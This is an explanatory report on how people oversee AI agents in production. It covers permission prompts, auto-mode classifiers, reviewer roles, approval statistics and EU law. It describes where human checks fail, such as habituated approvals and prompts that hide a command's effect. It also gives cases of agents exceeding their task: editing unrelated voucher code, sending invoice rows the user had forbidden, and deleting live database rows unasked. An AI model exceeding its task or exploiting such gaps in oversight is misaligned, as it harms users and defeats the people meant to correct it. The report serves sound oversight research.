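# Human oversight of AI agents in production: who does it and what their interventions show

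## What it means to have a person in the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, to pursue a goal a person has set. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run parts of their operations. People usually say there is "a person in the loop" when somebody can accept, change, refuse or stop an agent's actions. In this report, that person is an overseer, whatever their job title. Overseers do very different jobs, from reading every command before it runs to looking over the finished work the next morning.

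Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, defines agents as AI systems that can use tools. A chatbot can explain how to repair a program but leaves someone else to make the change, whereas an agent can edit the file itself. Each action an agent takes through a tool, such as editing a file or querying a database, is a tool call, which researchers can count.

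An agent is in production when people use it for work with real consequences, rather than in a test or demonstration. The boundary is not sharp. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 systems that had reached production or a pilot.

When told to fix failing tests, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model uses the result of each tool call to choose the next one. A turn is the agent's work from a human message until it next stops, and a session is the whole conversation, made up of turns. Anthropic put the median turn in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, instead defines a turn as each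 pass through the cycle of calling tools and using their results, so the test-fixing job would be one turn by the first definition and several by the second. Readers need to know which definition a rate "per turn" uses to interpret it.

### Before, during and after

Before an agent acts, a person can oversee it by approving or rejecting what it proposes. With a permission prompt, the agent asks to take one specific action and waits for the answer. With plan approval, the agent describes a set of changes it would make, and the overseer accepts the plan or sends it back. The program around the model enforces permissions, as Anthropic's documentation explains, so telling the model to be careful doesn't change what it can access.

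An auto-approve setting lets an agent act without a person approving each action. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several levels of oversight. Manual mode requires approval for most file edits, network access and shell commands. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and a few routine file operations without approval but still prompts the user about other commands. Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of a person and blocks some, such as those that go beyond the user's request. When Anthropic published its usage study in February 2026, Claude Code prompted the user about each action by default. Current versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode, so new users who want those prompts have to turn them on.

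The overseer can watch the agent work and step in. Stopping the agent while it works is called an interruption. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. The overseer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it once the current calls finish. Interrupting demands more of a person than answering a prompt, because the overseer has to be watching and decide to act without being asked. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approved more than new users and also interrupted more, which suggests that at least some of them had moved from approving actions to watching the agent.

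The overseer can review the result once the agent has finished. In software, this often happens in a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back before they join the project. Other trades have similar checks. In one deployment that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent recommends actions on live computer systems and engineers carry them out. The engineers' check comes after the agent's analysis but before anyone acts on the systems, so whether it counts as a check before or after the action depends on which of those two steps is meant.

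Edits, corrections, refusals and halts are interventions. An approval is also an oversight decision, but it is not an intervention because it lets the work go ahead as proposed. Some writers use the term more loosely, including Pan and colleagues, who report that 68 percent of deployed agents run at most ten steps before "human intervention". Their figure measures how many steps an agent takes before a person gets involved, and that person may simply approve the work.

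### A billing bug from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a subscription company charges customers twice for the overlapping days when they change plans mid-month. A developer opens Claude Code, switches to plan mode and asks the agent to find and fix the bug.

In plan mode, the agent reads code and runs exploratory commands but doesn't edit the source files. By default, the classifier vets those commands rather than the developer. The agent then presents a plan to correct the function that calculates part-month charges, add a test for mid-month changes and run the billing tests. The developer sees a description of the work and perhaps little of the code behind it. She can edit the plan in a text editor, send it back with comments or approve it. When she approves it, she also chooses how the agent will proceed, because one "yes" on the menu starts auto mode and another keeps a prompt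 on every edit. The keyboard shortcut that normally changes modes approves the plan here, so a developer who only means to leave plan mode can approve a plan by mistake. This developer chooses to be prompted for every edit. The agent hasn't changed the source code yet, so she has nothing in it to undo.

A permission prompt shows a developer the agent's change to the charging function, and she allows it. Another asks to run the billing tests. She can judge each action, but whether it belongs to the right fix depends on files that the prompt doesn't show. Refusing a command is easy because it hasn't run yet, but undoing it later may be harder. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its editing tools change it, and she can rewind to that copy, but Anthropic warns that rewinding does not restore files changed by shell commands. If the test command overwrites a file of sample invoices, she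 will need version control, the project's history of its files, to get the old one back.

She allows the tests and then, tired of approving edits one at a time, switches to accept-edits mode. A minute later she notices edits to the code for discount vouchers, which has nothing to do with the bug, and presses Escape. The agent stops, but the edits it has already made stay in the files. Rewinding the code to her last message would undo the good correction along with the voucher edits, so she tells the agent to remove the voucher edits and leave that code alone.

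If the agent had sent refunds through the payment service, neither remedy would have brought the money back. Claude Code's saved copies cover only files. Anthropic directs users to permissions for databases, outside services and software releases, but permissions can only stop an action before it happens.

The agent's turn ends with the tests passing. The developer reads the changed lines and finds that the agent rounds each day's charge to the nearest cent, whereas the company rounds only the monthly total. She corrects two lines by hand. At this stage she can see and reverse any change to the project's files, but only she knows why she made the correction, and she doesn't have to tell the agent or anyone else.

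She opens a pull request on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. Her colleague now sees the parts of the page described in GitHub's *About pull requests*: a description, the history of the changes, the results of automated checks and the altered lines. He does not see the session. Anthropic explains that Claude Code stores it by default as a file on the developer's own machine, so he will learn about the voucher detour only if she mentions it.

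GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and that the people who run a project can require approval before merging. The colleague requests changes because no test covers customers who pay yearly. The agent adds one, he approves, and the fix is merged. If the fix turns out to be wrong, somebody can reverse it with a new pull request, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes, but this doesn't undo any invoices sent in the meantime.

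### In, on and out of the loop

The terms for these arrangements began in control engineering and later became central to arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines three. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires on its own, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* applies "on the loop" to automation in general, where a person monitors the system and intervenes only on exception.

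The billing repair fits all of them. The developer was in the loop at each permission prompt, on the loop while she watched edits go by, and out of the loop for the exploratory commands that the classifier vetted. Her colleague was out of the loop all afternoon and then in it for the merge. Whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, makes the same point with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to its target. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance.

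The labels also don't measure how much a person can do. Human Rights Watch classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited. It cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who says that operators of an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets have half a second to overrule it, and that few are willing to try. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating the person nominally in charge. In *The End of the Loop*, which is about the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the concept of a person in the loop suited simpler, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex.

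That may be too strong for agents. The labels work well enough for one action at one moment, but less well for a whole product. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of the tool calls it sampled from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Even a perfect count would group a person who reads every command with one who glances at a few.

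### Oversight, labelling and testing

In machine learning, "human in the loop" often has another meaning. IEEE includes people who annotate data or review outputs during a model's training or evaluation. An annotator who marks a thousand invoices as correct or incorrect helps shape a model, but no single mark determines a customer's bill. A tester who tries an agent before release can choose the tasks and discard the results. The overseer of an agent in production doesn't choose the tasks, and any mistake she misses reaches somebody.

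Surveys sometimes group these activities together. Pan and colleagues report that 74 percent of the 31 practitioners who answered their question on evaluation relied on human checks. Their interviews show that these checks include experts helping to build test sets during development as well as experts approving an agent's actions in live use. The 74 percent figure therefore does not show how many agents are supervised by a person while they work.

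Production records are useful evidence because they come from real work, but it is easy to misread what the interventions show about the agent. In the billing case, the developer stopped the agent because it had strayed from its task. Her rounding correction supplied a company rule that perhaps nobody had written down, and her colleague's request concerned a gap that she had also missed. An analyst who counted all three as agent failures would be clearly right only about the first. If the colleague had not thought of yearly customers, the agent would have scored better even though the code would have been worse.

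These overseers may not be typical of people who oversee agents in other fields. The developer could run tests, read every changed line and undo most changes. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, where the first sign of an error may be a financial loss or a delay for a patient. The people who oversee that agent may catch different errors than a programmer would, and catch them much later, but whether they do cannot be determined from records of programmers at work.

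## Who the overseers are

The developer in the billing case knew what she had asked the agent to do, had watched some of its work, and could stop it. Her colleague, who oversaw the same agent, knew the codebase but saw only the result, and could only hold up the merge. Overseers in an insurance office or a call centre differ in similar ways, and the errors they miss often harm somebody else.

### Six positions around the work

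The person who delegates a task usually knows best what the agent should achieve. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about overseeing agents in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. Much of the oversight they described came before the agent started work. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others discussed the plan with the agent and revised it, or divided a large job into pieces small enough to check. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. This seems at odds with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often, though Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finish before there is much to watch.

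These users can usually stop the agent at any moment, but they may have little control over how it is set up. One developer used an agent that another team had installed, and assumed that team had also picked the model. When the agent makes a mistake, the user is the first person affected, because she has to spend time understanding and repairing code she didn't write. Mistakes she misses affect her employer and its customers. Some of the developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system.

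A colleague who reviews a pull request has less information than the person who delegated the task, and so relies on that person. The developer who read every line did so partly because colleagues make decisions that "rely on you knowing exactly how this code works". If a developer has only skimmed the code, two people may approve it without either understanding it, and the team then has to maintain it. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked people about agents they ran themselves, so the interviews provide little evidence about reviewers.

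Outside software, the overseer is often an expert in the subject. In the insurance case that Pan and colleagues describe, the agent looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A nurse can judge the medical argument better than most of the people who built the agent, and she can reject its output. But experts see only some of the responses. A second AI model scores its confidence in each one, and the team sends experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. If a high-scoring response contains a mistake, an expert sees it only if it is in the sample. Such a mistake may delay the patient's approval and lose somebody money.

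Operations engineers, who keep live computer systems running, can have a stronger position. When an agent only recommends actions for engineers to carry out, an engineer who isn't convinced can decline to act. Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents to reading data. One of these agents writes bug reports and proposes a plan but cannot change the live system. This restriction protects well against a harmful command, but less well against a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible, especially if the engineer reads it during an outage. The downtime harms the company and its users, but the engineer is the one who ran the command.

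A customer-service worker who reviews an agent's drafts can send, rewrite or discard them. She knows what the customer has said and probably what the company allows, but she is unlikely to control how the agent works. There is little evidence about this group. The 20 case studies include one agent that helps sales staff with customer care, one of only four agents with a firm limit on response time. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the staff rewrite or reject its suggestions. If a worker sends a wrong answer about a refund, the customer or the company loses money, and she may well receive the complaint.

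Staff at AI laboratories oversee agents that their own employer builds. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it. Anthropic acknowledges that respondents may have interpreted that phrase differently, with some ruling out any task that needed checking. The survey may also not distinguish respondents who could fully delegate nothing from those who could delegate a fifth of their work. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, offers "0-20%" as the lowest answer to a question about full delegation 12 months ahead, and the question about the present may have used the same bands.

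These employees have early access to new tools and may in some cases be able to change the agent as well as stop it. An error in a laboratory's own code may only delay its work, but it could also end up in a product that other people use. The survey dates from August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the company's most capable models, so its staff may delegate quite differently now.

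One person can hold several of these positions. A nurse who starts an agent on a case and later signs off on its answer both delegates the work and validates it. If she left something out of her request, she may overlook the same thing when she checks the result.

### Where builders put people

Pan and colleagues report that, of the 69 deployed systems whose builders named a field, 48 percent served technology, 44 percent finance and banking, and 42 percent corporate services. The figures overlap because builders could name more than one field. Slightly over half of the systems mainly served a company's own employees. Interviewees said that companies often start with their own staff because mistakes do less harm there and someone is on hand to step in.

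All the survey questions were optional, and only 60 builders said how long their agents run alone. Of those agents, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person got involved, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems tended to run longer. Builders told interviewers that they limited the number of steps on purpose, partly because an agent's planning is hard to predict.

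Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the tasks in advance. The designer of such a system has already made many of the decisions that a developer makes during a Claude Code session, so the overseer has fewer left to judge. A short run should be easier to check than a long one, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the danger, since a single payment can do more harm than nine searches.

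The survey's 74 percent figure covers human checks both in development and in live use. If an expert misjudges a test answer during development, the team can still fix the flaw before the agent reaches a customer, but a wrong recommendation that an expert approves in live use may be carried out.

In practice the two activities overlap. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback, live monitoring and A/B testing, which compares two versions by giving them to different users. People who use such an agent are also helping to test it, perhaps without knowing it.

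The survey respondents build agents. Their answers show where they put a person in the process, but not how carefully that person reads or whether she feels able to refuse. The nurses and sales staff might have given a different account.

### What expertise adds

Overseers who know the subject check an agent differently from those who don't. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully. Nine of the 13 were working within their own field, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

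Three developers with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they still watched its decisions and checked whether the program worked. Two refused to let the agent install software packages, and one used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs, to find faulty code. General experience can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, but not all of it, because a program may appear to work and still contain a fault that only someone reading the code carefully would find.

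The developers also kept the agent's assignments small. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never had the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well, and none said that an agent could replace human decision-making.

That sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI-related projects, received 249 responses and analysed 99. They sought out people who were positive about AI because they wanted to learn how such people work. The 13 developers also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people about their habits instead of observing them, and several admitted to skimming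 the agent's output or trusting it when the work was beyond their expertise. Both samples are small, but together they suggest that the claim in Huang and colleagues' title, that professionals "control" their agents, is too strong.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, including many with little experience. It draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python can rank as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce.

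Anthropic also used the model to judge whether users had achieved their goals. It counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had succeeded and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate people in software jobs from everyone else.

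Sessions that ran into trouble are more relevant to oversight. After an error, a failed test or another sign of difficulty, experts still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

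Anthropic interprets its results to mean that overseers need to understand the problem more than they need to be programmers. The evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse. A session that goes well may make the user look more expert, and a user who says "that works" adds to the evidence of success even if she is mistaken. Anthropic compared the ratings with automatically recorded data and a stronger model's judgments, but it could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards. Experts may also succeed because they give better instructions, rather than because they catch more mistakes.

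Experts, who are best able to check the agent, also have more to check after each prompt. Their prompts typically led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with about five for novices.

### Does appointing an overseer secure oversight?

When OpenAI introduced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", since the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) treat this as typical of how the industry thinks about oversight. This view is roughly that agents sometimes make mistakes, but a supervisor can notice a mistake and stop it before it does harm, so a company that assigns a supervisor has dealt with the danger.

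The weak point is the supervisor's ability to stop mistakes. She can stop one only if she can recognise it and has the information that would reveal it, time to look and the authority to act. Passi and Singh divide the conditions slightly differently, into knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and argue that intervention depends on the other three.

Their example from a biology laboratory shows that competence involves knowing how the work should be done. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the laboratory's margin. The lead researcher could see the fault because he knew how the calculation should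 be done, whereas someone without that knowledge would have seen only a correct number.

Careful review does not make up for a lack of expertise. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Expertise may also fade. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that if Claude wrote most of the code, they would lose the skills they needed to criticise it. Although this is a worry rather than a measurement, employers who rely on experienced staff to supervise agents have reason to take it seriously.

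A competent overseer still needs the right information. The laboratory's final answer did not reveal the shortcut, and the team found it only by reviewing the agent's steps. Such records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. An overseer could instead ask an agent to explain what it did, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.

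Checking an agent's work takes time, and people usually use agents to save time. One developer said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change something else, so the reviewer has to read the code again. Passi and Singh want employers to provide dedicated time and staff for oversight rather than add it to a full workload.

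An overseer's authority depends partly on what they may stop. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to rerun a task. A nurse who can reject a bad insurance request but can't take the agent out of service may end up correcting the same error every day. Even a formal right to reject requests may have little effect if her manager judges her by how many cases she closes.

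An overseer catches a mistake only if all four conditions hold. Suppose each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The numbers are invented, and the conditions aren't independent, since an overseer who is short of time also takes in less information. But an organisation could meet each condition fairly reliably and still have an overseer who misses about a third of the mistakes.

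Passi and Singh show that oversight can fail in these ways, but not how often it does. The laboratory's researchers were testing agents on prepared tasks, so they were looking for faults, and no real result depended on the answer. Overseers in production may well find oversight harder. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame. Madeleine Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Passi and Singh draw on. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the people behind it. The operations engineer is an obvious candidate, because the engineer ran the command, even if the agent's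 diagnosis was wrong and the evidence was buried in its records.

Ben Green made a broader case against relying on overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, public agencies should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Green was writing about government decisions, before today's agents, but the same burden of proof would suit companies that use agents.

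If the company is going to run the agent anyway, it is hard to dispute that a named and trained overseer is still better than none. An overseer who catches one mistake in five prevents some harm and gives customers somebody to complain to. Passi and Singh themselves hold that agents will always need human oversight.

The reply is much weaker if the company would not have used the agent without an overseer to point to, because the fair comparison is then with no agent, or with a more limited one, such as an agent that can read a live system but not change it. If the overseer takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching, the appointment has also made her worse off, even if it makes customers a little safer. Companies have good reason to appoint an overseer, but her presence is a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

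### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

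Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article expressly guarantees the overseer enough time, although "support" could be read to include it.

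Dhanorkar and colleagues' claim that oversight is becoming a "strict legal mandate" for engineering organisations is too broad for most of the work their developers described. An agent that repairs a billing system would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those for hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a company that uses an agent to rank job applicants has no duty under Article 26 to make sure the agent's overseer has the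 training or the authority to overrule it.

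## Approving and refusing

In the billing case, the developer approved the agent's change to the charging function and then the agent's request to run the tests. A record of her session would contain the same two approvals whether she read both requests and agreed with them, trusted the agent and didn't look, or pressed the key from habit after pressing it thirty times that afternoon. Her approvals are evidence about the agent's work only if she checked it.

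Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. The answers overlap because people handle some requests differently from others. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the prompts off, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

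A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people were describing their own diligence.

### What a prompt leaves out

Someone who reads a prompt carefully may still not know what she is agreeing to. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The paper traces 31 of the 290 problem reports it examines partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

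The missing information may also be several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who checks only those two things will approve sending the invoice rows she prohibited.

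Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next action, approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. Their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and they approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

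A fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one place. Unsafe approvals fell again, though with 20 people per screen this last drop could be due to chance. Volunteers still approved 24 percent of unsafe requests, even though they had every relevant fact and half of the requests were unsafe.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures on real approvals. Its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not reflect any change in users' behaviour.

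Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate to mean that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If one request in 5,000 were harmful, an overseer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.98 percent, more than real users do. On the same assumption, harmful requests could account for at most one in 150 of the refusals Anthropic recorded.

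People must therefore refuse for other reasons, and Salerno and colleagues found several. Two-thirds of their respondents were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task, whether or not it was dangerous. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. In the record, that refusal would look as if the user had rejected a mistake, although the agent was right about what needed doing. A refusal of one command also doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say which.

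Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the single-line commands that dominate production prompts give them the least.

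But rejecting a plan is milder than refusing a command. Anthropic's documentation shows that the menu option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning". A developer who likes the plan but wants one more test would choose it, and Anthropic would presumably count her among the 39 percent. The gap suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't mean they are 13 times better at finding faults in plans than in commands.

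Users never see a prompt for many actions. They can write an allow-rule, a standing instruction to let a certain kind of command run without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run almost any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts.

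The 97 percent figure leaves out all the actions that allow-rules approved automatically. Someone who writes an allow-rule approves thousands of later commands at once, most of which she will never see. She may have written it because she trusted the agent, or because she wanted the prompts to stop. The rule also filters out routine requests, so she sees only the more unusual ones and may refuse a larger share of them without having become more careful.

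### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To measure how often people approve dangerous requests, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous. One way is to plant an error and count how many people catch it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but nobody told them which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times, or in 13.6 percent of cases. Anthropic also tested the classifier behind auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

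Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. This suggests that people who review commands as these testers did will catch few of the ones a classifier misses.

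Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, a decline in attention to a repeated request that has nearly always proved harmless. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the rate may instead have dropped because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

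The 13.6 percent figure is probably a poor estimate of how many such commands developers would catch while guarding their own company's database. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people who suspect that nothing real is at stake have little reason to read the commands. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless ones during the study. The missing rate for harmless commands matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In earlier tests on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones, so it evidently doesn't block everything.

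Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It designed the comparison, sells the classifier and published the result in the announcement. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that only severe limitations could account for all of it.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of those overreaching actions, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

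That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the participants had an easier job. They met an unrequested action every two or three prompts, and the prompts described each one in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The day also ended after 18 prompts, before much habit could form. But a person might welcome some of the actions that Yan counted as overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but approving it wasn't a mistake for a participant who thought it was a good idea.

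### The change of default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option in March 2026, in a research preview for Team customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and on August 14 Hall reported that the change had taken effect (*PSA*, 2026). The new default applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and business customers on the Enterprise plan or the API still had to opt in.

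Later versions removed most of that distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change beyond programming. Based on a check of the settings on November 12, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions that still start in Manual mode, including sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law and sessions that other software starts without a person present.

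These changes make later records harder to compare with earlier ones. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The remaining prompts therefore tend to come from sessions where something has already looked wrong, so 97 percent is no longer a sensible benchmark for them. When software starts a session in Manual mode with no person present, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. An analyst could mistake those refusals for human decisions.

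Anthropic supported the change with data from real sessions as well as the tester study. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

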